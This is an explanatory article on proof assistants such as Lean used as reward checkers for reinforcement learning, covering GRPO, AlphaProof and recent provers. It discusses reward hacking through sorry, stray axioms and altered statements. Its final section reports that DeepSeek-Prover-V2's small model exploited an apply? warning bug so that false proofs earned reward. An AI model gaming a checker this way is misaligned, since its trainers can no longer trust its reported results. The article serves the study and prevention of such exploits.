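# Formal proof assistants as verifiers for reinforcement learning

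## How a proof checker becomes a reward signal

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013 and which mathematicians now favour. For most of the history of these systems, people wrote the formal proofs themselves, and the work was slow. The Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic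 announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days.

AI developers also use proof assistants to train the models that write formal proofs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The scoring procedure is often the weak point, because the model can learn to score well without accomplishing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A proof assistant scores proofs mechanically and is very hard to fool, since a proof either passes the check or fails. What a passing proof establishes depends on how the checker works.

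### One theorem, from tactics to kernel

Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, uses this example, shown here with added comments:

```
theorem test
    (p q : Prop)         -- any two propositions
    (hp : p)             -- a proof of the first
    (hq : q)             -- a proof of the second
    : p ∧ q ∧ p := by    -- the claim, then its proof
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
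  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, except the comments after the double dashes, which Lean ignores. It means that for any propositions p and q, given a proof hp of p and a proof hq of q, "p and (q and p)" holds. The word `by` starts the proof, and each line below it is a tactic, a command that carries out one proof step.

Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the statements still to be proved. At the start there is one, p ∧ q ∧ p. The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B", so applying it replaces the goal with two, p and q ∧ p. The tactic `exact hp` closes the goal p using `hp`, the proof of p we already have. A second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines close those, leaving no goals.

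The tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof itself is an expression, the proof term, which Lean prints on request:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

This term is a function that takes any two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a proof of their conjunction. The Lean documentation also has a shorter script for the same theorem, with two tactics instead of five, which produces exactly the same term. What Lean finally checks contains no record of how the author found the proof.

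Before Lean checks a proof, its elaborator turns what the user wrote into full terms. In the example above, it expands the angle brackets, so the body of the term becomes `And.intro` applied to the propositions p and q ∧ p and to two proofs, hp and a further `And.intro` term built from hq and hp. The elaborator infers the propositions, so the user doesn't have to type them as arguments. It also runs tactics, expands notation, and rewrites recursive definitions in terms of a few primitive operations. The code that does this is large and complicated, and Lean's users can extend it.

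The kernel, a small core program, then decides whether the term is a valid proof. Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof is type checking. A compiler does the same kind of check when it rejects a program that adds a number to a word. For `test`, the kernel confirms that hp has type p, that the inner term has type q ∧ p, and that `And.intro` applied to the two has the type in the statement. If a faulty tactic had put hq where hp belongs, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term. According to Lean's manual, this is why bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole.

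The kernel can be small because the elaborator does the difficult work first. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the same manual, the kernel has no termination checker and does not need to infer omitted arguments. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, lists only a few parts: names, universe levels (which sort types by size), expressions, declarations, environments that map names to declarations, and code for manipulating expressions.

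Two features of Lean let a proof pass with less justification than it appears to have. One is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean still accepts the theorem, with a warning, if `sorry` replaces the five tactics above. In an example from the textbook, a careless step turns the goal 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary x, and `sorry` closes that goal even though it can't be proved. Lean records that any proof using `sorry` depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves any statement.

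The other feature is that users can declare their own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Any statement can be proved from a false axiom, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from earlier theorems. Lean's guide to validating proofs treats three axioms as standard and benign: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (which makes related elements equal when a set is divided into classes). Any other axiom on the list is worth checking. Inherited axioms matter because Lean's editor puts tick marks beside a proved theorem even when a lemma it depends on ends in `sorry`.

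Unlike `test`, most proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's community library, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines. For example, a proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality cites it from Mathlib.

### Isabelle's protected theorems

Lean stores the proof term, so other programs can check it again. This meets what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small independent program, which someone who distrusts the original system could write, be able to verify the finished proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Lean has come with four kernels besides the official one, and that a single command runs a development through all of them.

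Isabelle descends from a different idea. In 1972 Robin Milner had a proof assistant, Stanford LCF, whose stored proofs kept filling the machine's memory, so he designed its successor not to store them. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains how this works. "Theorem" is an abstract data type, a kind of value that only one protected module can create, and the module's only operations are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. Other code can hold theorems and pass them around, but it can obtain a new one only by calling a rule. To prove p ∧ q ∧ p, a tactic would call the conjunction rule on the theorems q and p, then again on p and the result, and discard the intermediate steps. Mike Gordon, the system's historian, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who erases the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest. Isabelle still rests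 on this foundation, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019).

Both designs give the same pass or fail during training. With Lean, the trainer can also save the proof terms that earned reward and check them later with a second kernel. Milner's architecture leaves no certificate to check, so anyone reviewing the results has to trust the module.

Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, thinks the advantage of certificates is overrated. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he points to a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two Lean checkers both accepted. Stored proofs are also large. The AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge published in November 2026 takes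 up 61.6 gigabytes when exported for rechecking. Paulson's point about the track record is fair, but it concerns checkers that programmers wrote separately in the hope that they would fail differently. Con-leche, one of the kernels that now ship with Lean, has a formal proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, which is a stronger reason for trust than agreement from a second checker.

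### Pass, fail and the size of the update

In a typical training loop, the policy (the model being trained) receives a formal statement and writes a complete proof, which Lean compiles. Each attempt is called a rollout. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained seven-billion-parameter models this way, with a reward if Lean validated the whole proof and a penalty for any failure, including syntax errors, unsolved goals and timeouts. There is no partial credit, so a proof with one bad step in fifty receives the same penalty as gibberish. The training ignored Lean's warnings as long as verification succeeded, since most warnings are about harmless issues such as redundant steps. But `sorry` also produces a warning rather than an error, so a trainer who ignores warnings needs a separate test for it.

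The oldest way to learn from a proof checker's verdicts in this field is expert iteration, for which Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Polu and colleagues. The policy attempts many theorems, and the trainer keeps only the proofs that passed, retrains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the improved model. The model therefore also learns to imitate any proof that should not have passed.

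Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, also learns from the failures. For each statement the policy writes a group of G proofs, and each proof i receives a reward R_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage, which states how much better the attempt did than its siblings:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in attempts with positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with negative advantage.

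Suppose eight attempts at a hard theorem yield one pass, with reward 1 for the pass and 0 for each failure. The mean reward is 0.125. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.875, so the variance is 0.875/8, or 0.109, and the standard deviation is 0.331. The pass therefore gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 would leave these normalized rewards the same, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift in rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale.

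In general, if a fraction s of the group passes, a pass gets √((1 − s)/s) and a failure gets −√(s/(1 − s)). For groups of eight:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The formula divides zero by zero in the rows for zero and eight, so those rows need a convention, and the sensible one is that the group has no effect on training. A theorem the policy has never proved therefore has no influence until an attempt passes. If only one attempt in the group passes, it gets the largest advantage the group size allows. With groups of 32, the size that Zhang and colleagues used, that would be +5.57, against −0.18 for each failure.

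This works very well when the lone pass is a real proof, because the model should learn from rare successes on hard problems. It is harmful when the pass is fake. GRPO judges an attempt only by its reward, so a trick that makes the checker accept an invalid proof of a theorem too hard for the policy earns the full +2.65, and the update makes the seven honest failures in the group less likely. The same trick would earn little on an easy theorem, where most of the group passes anyway, so the incentive to cheat is strongest on theorems the policy can rarely prove.

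GRPO does contain a brake. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, the objective for each token is

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where r is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the attempt. Once r passes 1.2, a positive advantage gives no further reason to raise it. This limits what one batch can do. It is no defence against a trick that goes on earning reward, because the next batch starts from the new probabilities and pushes again.

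### Four conditions for the reward to mean what it should

Four conditions must hold before Lean's acceptance of a proof means that the model solved the problem. They matter because a single false pass can have a large effect.

1. The kernel accepts only valid derivations.
2. The proof has no gap and uses no axiom beyond the standard ones.
3. The submission proves the theorem that the trainer set.
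4. That theorem says what its author meant.

How much scrutiny a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean's guide distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems right for reinforcement learning, because training searches for whatever the checker rewards. It can find loopholes much as a person looking for them would, even if the policy doesn't intend to mislead.

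Kernels do have bugs, as the Collatz episode showed. But Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Even con-leche's guarantee has limits, because its proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and the compiler that builds it could be faulty. De Moura's answer to the compiler problem is to run a second version, translated into the programming language Rust, reasoning that two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

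Gaps and stray axioms are the easiest to rule out, because `#print axioms` reveals both. But the trainer has to run the command and reject any proof that uses an axiom outside the permitted list.

The trainer must check that the policy proved the theorem it was set, because Lean lets a file change notation and extend the elaborator, so a submission can repeat the statement word for word while altering its meaning. Lean addresses this with a tool named comparator. The trainer writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submission inside a sandbox, exports the proof, and then, outside the sandbox, replays it through the kernel and checks that the theorem it proves matches the trusted one. Mismatches also arise without trickery. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, examines a large release of AI-written papers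 from OpenAI and finds that for around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one case, the paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves a corollary from the paper instead.

No tool checks whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. According to the current Lean manual, "Lean can establish that a statement has been proven ..." Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, reaches the same view from practice, that human experts must check formalized statements because nothing does so automatically. Buzzard's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural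 number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A reader who knows Lean spots that one quickly, but other statements are much harder to read. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, and an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that, as far as Buzzard knows, no human claims to have checked carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a botched statement would usually be false and so have no proof. This argument has some force for one famous theorem, but it applies poorly to training, where a mistake may just as well make a statement easier to prove and the model is rewarded for whatever it can prove. The scale also makes careful reading difficult. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1.52 million formal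 statements, and for the hundreds of thousands that a model had translated from ordinary mathematical text, the check they describe is that Lean could compile them.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of thorough checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists separate results for the kernels, the axioms and the match with a trusted statement file. The theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, a single line about the zeros of the zeta function, so any mathematician who trusts the library's zeta function can check that the theorem states the hypothesis correctly.

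Other automatic rewards are less strict. Unit tests run a program on a finite list of inputs, so a program that handles only those inputs gets full marks, whereas the theorem `test` covers every p and q. A grading model reads an answer and estimates its quality, so a policy can learn phrasing that raises its score, while phrasing has no effect on a kernel's verdict. Tests and graders can also fail in the way the fourth condition describes, by measuring something other than what their designer wanted. Their great advantage is that they don't require a formal statement of the task, which for most tasks nobody knows how to write.

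### Why checking is cheap

A reward is useful only if it is practical to compute thousands of times, and proofs suit this because they are easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 50 plausible tactics at each step. There are then about 10¹⁷ possible sequences, and the prover has to find one that works. The finished proof term already contains every choice, so the kernel only confirms that each step follows a rule. Its work grows with the length of the proof and hardly at all with the difficulty of finding it.

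The Riemann hypothesis was open from 1859 until 2026. When Sutherland ran con-leche on the exported proof, which has nearly 1.5 million declarations, it accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The nanoda kernel, written in Rust, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Even a short proof step can require a long calculation, because the kernel must sometimes compute two expressions to check that they agree. Five of the 175,187 modules in the Riemann proof hit the default step limit of another checker, lean4lean, on such calculations, and passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Compiling the source also takes more work than checking the finished term, because Lean has to run all the tactics again. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's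 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he succeeded only after the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Training problems are far smaller than that. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 proofs and capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens. They count a timeout as a failure, so a correct but slow proof is penalized like a wrong one. This rule deprives the policy of some good examples but never rewards a bad one.

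## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning on machine-translated problems

Programs that learn to prove theorems predate today's language models, and the systems described here have since been superseded. TacticToe, built for the proof assistant HOL4, learned from human-written proofs which tactic to try at each step. Google's DeepHOL (2019) added reinforcement learning, so the prover also learned from proofs it had found itself. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) used a language model to write the proof steps. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search (2022) guided such a model with a search modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) wrote whole proofs and was trained with GRPO, using Lean's check of each proof as the reward. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that GPT-f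 with expert iteration proved only 36.6% of miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and HyperTree Proof Search only 41.0%.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. It follows the approach of AlphaZero, which needed only one starting position to learn Go, the empty board. A prover needs many different statements to attempt, and people have written relatively few in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate statements from ordinary mathematical text into Lean.

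### Eighty million statements

The translator was a version of DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, from pre-algebra to olympiad level, and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote similar explanations for the existing translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

The next round used the prover to grade the translator. For problems that an expert had already formalized, the model wrote its own version, and AlphaProof tried to prove in Lean, on a small computing budget, that the two statements were equivalent. Translations that passed were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The test is weaker on easy problems. Any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so a prover that can prove both has shown their equivalence even if they are about different things. The small budget helps because,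 on a hard problem, the prover can't prove each statement separately and has to find a real connection between them.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. There were many statements per problem because DeepMind took several translations of each and reran the process as the model improved. Where a problem asked for an answer ("find all n such that..."), the pipeline inserted a plausible one so that there was something to prove. This process took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning run.

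When the final translator made one attempt at each of 50 olympiad problems, Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, but only 33.3% in combinatorics.

### The reward and the search

AlphaProof writes a proof one tactic at a time, and Lean runs each tactic as it is generated, whereas Leanabell-Prover writes a whole proof before Lean checks any of it. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals and hypotheses. It outputs a policy, which proposes tactics, and a value, which estimates how many more tactics the proof will take. Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

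The agent receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, with no bonus for finishing. These penalties stop when the proof is complete, so the shortest proof has the highest total. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the return (the total reward from that point on) counts only the longest branch. For example, the script for the theorem `test` from the previous section, p ∧ q ∧ p, has five tactics, so a plain sum would give −5. Under AlphaProof's rule, the first `apply And.intro` adds −1 and leaves two goals, p and q ∧ p. The goal p needs one more tactic. The other goal needs another split and then one tactic on each side, so its longest branch is two tactics deep. The return is therefore −3. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it encourages the agent to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. The agent gets no credit for partial progress, since the system discards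 failed attempts however close they came.

To find proofs, AlphaProof builds a tree of proof states. It repeatedly walks down the tree from the original theorem, and at each state s it takes the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

Q measures how promising the tactic looks and equals 0.99^(d − 1), where d is the estimated number of tactics still needed. A goal one tactic from completion scores 1, and a goal eleven tactics away scores about 0.90. The rest of the formula favours tactics that the search has tried less often. N(s,a) counts earlier visits to a tactic, the sum runs over all tactics at that state, π is the probability the policy gave the tactic, and c(s) sets the weight on exploration. At the end of each walk, the policy generates six new tactics, Lean runs them, and the search drops those that fail. Where a goal has split,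 the search first tries the part estimated to be hardest, because the proof needs every part.

Hubert and colleagues report in their supplement that they set τ to 200, so the policy's probabilities have almost no effect on the choice among tactics already in the tree. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets a factor of 0.997, and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.977. The policy matters mainly because it determines which six tactics enter the tree. By the published formula, a state gets a second batch of six only after about 2,150 visits, while the search budget for a new training problem starts at 250 simulations.

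When the search finds a proof, the policy is trained to imitate its tactics and the value function is trained to predict its returns. Failed attempts have no effect on the network. This makes AlphaProof closer to expert iteration than to GRPO. The reward of −1 per tactic affects the policy only indirectly, because the value function is trained on that reward, the search uses the value function to look for short proofs, and the policy is trained on the proofs the search finds. A false proof would also become a training example, but without the outsized weight that GRPO gives to the only success in a group.

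DeepMind had to guard against false proofs because its training environment contains two axioms that can prove anything. One, `internalSorry`, temporarily closes the goals that the agent is not working on. The other switches the task from proving a statement to disproving it, and has the form (α → False) → α. If α is False, the premise becomes False → False, which is trivially true, so the axiom gives a proof of False. Both axioms are private, which discourages their use elsewhere, but the real protection is a final check. Standard Lean compiles a file containing the full statement and the finished proof, and a custom command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check rejects proofs that have gaps or use other axioms, and confirms that each proof proves the statement that the system assigned.

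### When a wrong translation helps

Much of this training data does not meet the remaining condition from the previous section, that a formal statement should match its author's intended meaning. Hubert and colleagues trained on it anyway, arguing that every formal statement is a valid problem to prove or disprove, however inaccurate the translation.

Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem works well enough as a training problem, even though it can't test whether a system can prove the real theorem. To disprove it, an agent has to find the counterexample with zeros and verify it in Lean. Lean checks the disproof as strictly as any other proof, because it is a proof of the statement's negation.

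Some of the machine-translated statements are false, so the agent has to look for disproofs as well as proofs to avoid wasting effort on them. A program called the matchmaker assigns the problems and sets the agent to attempt a disproof half the time. It gives full weight to new problems and to those the agent solves only some of the time. The weight falls to 0.1 for a problem that stays unsolved after eight attempts and to 0.001 for one proved twelve times in a row. The matchmaker never reassigns a disproved statement.

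Some mistranslated problems are of little use for training. If a problem's hypotheses contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and the agent can finish the proof without doing any of the intended mathematics. The low weight on mastered problems limits the waste, but the policy still learns from those proofs to look for contradictions in the hypotheses, which helps mostly on badly written problems.

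Translation errors are probably more harmful when they cluster in one subject, because the prover then gets less practice in it. Combinatorics had the least accurate translations, and it is also AlphaProof's weakest subject. At the largest budget, the system proved 20.3% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra. Poor translations may have contributed to this gap, but combinatorics may also be harder to prove in Lean.

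A wrong translation is useless when the goal is to solve the original problem. Lean would accept a proof of a mistranslated olympiad problem, but a human judge should give it no points.

### Training on a single problem

A problem that the agent never solves contributes nothing to training, even if it is the one problem the agent needs to solve. AlphaProof addresses this with test-time reinforcement learning, which continues training after the system receives that problem.

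It starts by generating variants of the target. Gemini, prompted with examples from a set of 791 problem–variant pairs, writes simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems in Lean. A separate program makes mechanical changes to the hypotheses and goals. Promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands for each target. A copy of the trained agent then runs the usual loop on the variants and the target together, and stops when it proves the target. The hope is that the agent can just manage to solve some variants, and that doing so changes its policy enough for it to solve harder ones.

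The variants only have to be syntactically valid. A false or pointless variant wastes some computing time but can't weaken the final result, because the target statement stays fixed and its proof goes through the same final check.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth seven points each, for pre-university students. DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had agreed to this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the automatic translator translated Problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly. Even the experts failed to formalize Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, on the first day.

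Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A public version of Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The candidate "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, where the sum is 3. AlphaProof's practice on false translations presumably helped it refute 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but it refuted only 7% for Problem 6.

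AlphaProof proved Problems 1 and 6, both in algebra, and Problem 2, in number theory. Each took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

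### What the extra computing bought

Hubert and colleagues also tested the later, published version of AlphaProof on three sets of problems kept out of its training: miniF2F, 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. They varied how much computing it could use per problem.

| Method and average budget per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
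|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the smallest budget, AlphaProof solved far more of the Putnam problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had solved 5.3%, and Kimina-Prover, which had solved 1.6%. Much of this performance came from the main training run. By the end of that run, the agent solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

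The benefit of test-time training is harder to judge from these figures. Going from 12 TPU-hours of search to 500 TPU-days of training added 14.6 points on the IMO problems, but used 1,000 times as much computing. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search, a 360-fold increase, had added 10.5 points. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore added between four and five points with either method. Test-time training continued to improve results at budgets far beyond those of the search runs in the table. Only a comparison using equal amounts of computing could show whether plain search would have done as well with 500 TPU-days.

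The gains also varied by subject. On the IMO set, the solve rate for number theory rose from 38.6% at the smallest budget to 75.7% at the largest, while the rate for combinatorics rose from 11.2% to 20.3%.

### Provers in late 2026

Other systems have since scored much higher than AlphaProof. When George Tsoukalas introduced PutnamBench, the source of the Putnam problems above, in July 2024, he told Lean users that the methods his team tried had solved just one of its 640 Lean problems (Tsoukalas 2024). On 25 August 2026 the benchmark's maintainers published a perfect score, so PutnamBench can no longer be used to distinguish between the best provers. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 672 problems in the current version, at an average cost of about $74 and a maximum of $1,469. The system also found errors in 28 of the formal statements,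 and the maintainers accepted its corrections.

The harder test now is LeanEval, a public leaderboard run by Lean's developers. They describe its problems as hard theorems, usually with a known proof in ordinary mathematics, that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. Comparator checks every submission automatically. In an early copy of the leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45 problems solved. Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, is now first with 264, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the organizers keep adding problems. Among the problems Axiom Prover has solved is the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set in space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension three.

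LeanEval also hosts AnnalsChallenge, which Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, describe. It consists of the main theorems of 50 papers published since 2020 in one of the leading mathematics journals. The team wrote the statements by hand, then had people and AI models audit them. The challenge opened on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October there were accepted proofs for 40 of the 50:

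| System | Theorems proved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Axiom Prover | 40 |
| Humanifa with GPT 5.6 Sol | 34 |
| NEAR AI with DeepSeek V4 | 33 |
| Tau | 23 |
| Midas | 20 |

Axiom Prover's total equals the overall total, so it proved every theorem that any other system proved. The ranking is weaker evidence of the systems' relative ability, because entrants chose their own computing budgets, number of attempts and amount of human help. They may also have worked from the published papers. Turning a known proof into Lean is a different task from the one AlphaProof faced at the Olympiad, where it had to find the proof itself.

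These results are also weak evidence about proof-checker rewards, because a place on the leaderboard does not show how a system was trained. Developers have documented such rewards for AlphaProof, Kimina-Prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and, in ByteDance's case, the original Seed-Prover in 2025. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* calls its prover an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble", which describes how it runs. Logical Intelligence says it fine-tuned Aleph to prove properties of code but does not name a reward. Judging by their names, the Humanifa and NEAR AI entries put additional software around general-purpose models. Such software can call Lean thousands of times on one problem, as Aleph does, whether or not Lean's verdicts were used to train the model.

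## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: accepted proofs with a hidden gap

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Within days, Lean users found that some of the smaller model's accepted proofs proved nothing. The paper *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes expert iteration followed by GRPO, with 32 attempts at each theorem and a standard reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise.

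### An unexpected skill

In a paragraph titled "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the first version of DeepSeek's report compares two models on PutnamBench, which then had 658 problems. The 671B model solved 49. The 7B model, when it wrote proofs without reasoning first, solved another 13, for a total of 62. Many of the 7B model's proofs used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns a cardinal number (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number. The larger model's proofs did not, and Ren and colleagues took this for a technique the small model had discovered.

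The scores were also odd because the 7B model did better on PutnamBench when it didn't reason first, the reverse of its results on the four other benchmarks in the report. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 PutnamBench problems without reasoning and 11 with it. The 671B model solved only 16 without reasoning.

In a thread started by Jiang (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a Lean user pointed out on 1 May that both of the small model's example proofs in the report's appendix used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance. A third false proof turned up among DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F. The model had stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, from which the problem follows, and put `apply?` where its proof should have been.

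DeepSeek later revised its report, which now describes the `Cardinal.toNat` pattern as the exploitation of a bug in Lean 4.9.0, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026). The 671B model's PutnamBench score also fell from 49 to 47, the figure in the abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2*. The suspicion InfoQ (2025) reported at the time, that the PutnamBench proofs were nonsense, was therefore too broad.

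### How the gap stayed hidden

People use `apply?` while still working on a proof. It searches the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them closes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, so the user can carry on with the rest of the proof. Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`, even though that word appears nowhere in the file.

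In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, this warning could disappear. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause, and the Lean developer Kim Morrison reduced the problem to three lines, shown here with added comments:

```
theorem f : False := by   -- claims to prove False
  have := Type _          -- brings in an unspecified universe level
  apply?                  -- finds no proof and leaves a gap
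```

Lean 4.9.0 reported no errors or warnings for this file. Two mechanisms combined to produce the silence.

Lean's own code inserts a special kind of `sorry`, called a synthetic `sorry`, after an error. The code is supposed to report the error first. Lean then suppresses later error messages that contain the synthetic `sorry`, since they are usually just consequences of the first error. But `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without reporting anything.

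The line with `Type _` causes an error because it introduces a universe level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention, which Lean forbids. Lean didn't show the error message because it contained the synthetic `sorry`, but the error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean therefore never reached the later step where it passes the theorem to the kernel and stores it, which is when it would have warned about `sorry`.

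The kernel never received a false proof, so it never accepted one. If the next line of the file uses `f`, Lean reports that `f` doesn't exist. Morrison called this a bad user interface bug, but not a soundness bug.

`Cardinal.toNat` did the same job as `Type _`, because cardinals also have a universe level. A sketch of the trick posted in Jiang's thread gives a "proof" that any two natural numbers n and m are equal. It converts each number to a cardinal and back, and uses `apply?` to equate the two results.

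Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, wrote in the thread that that version's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new version probably did the same. If so, a false proof that produced no warning earned the same reward as a valid one.

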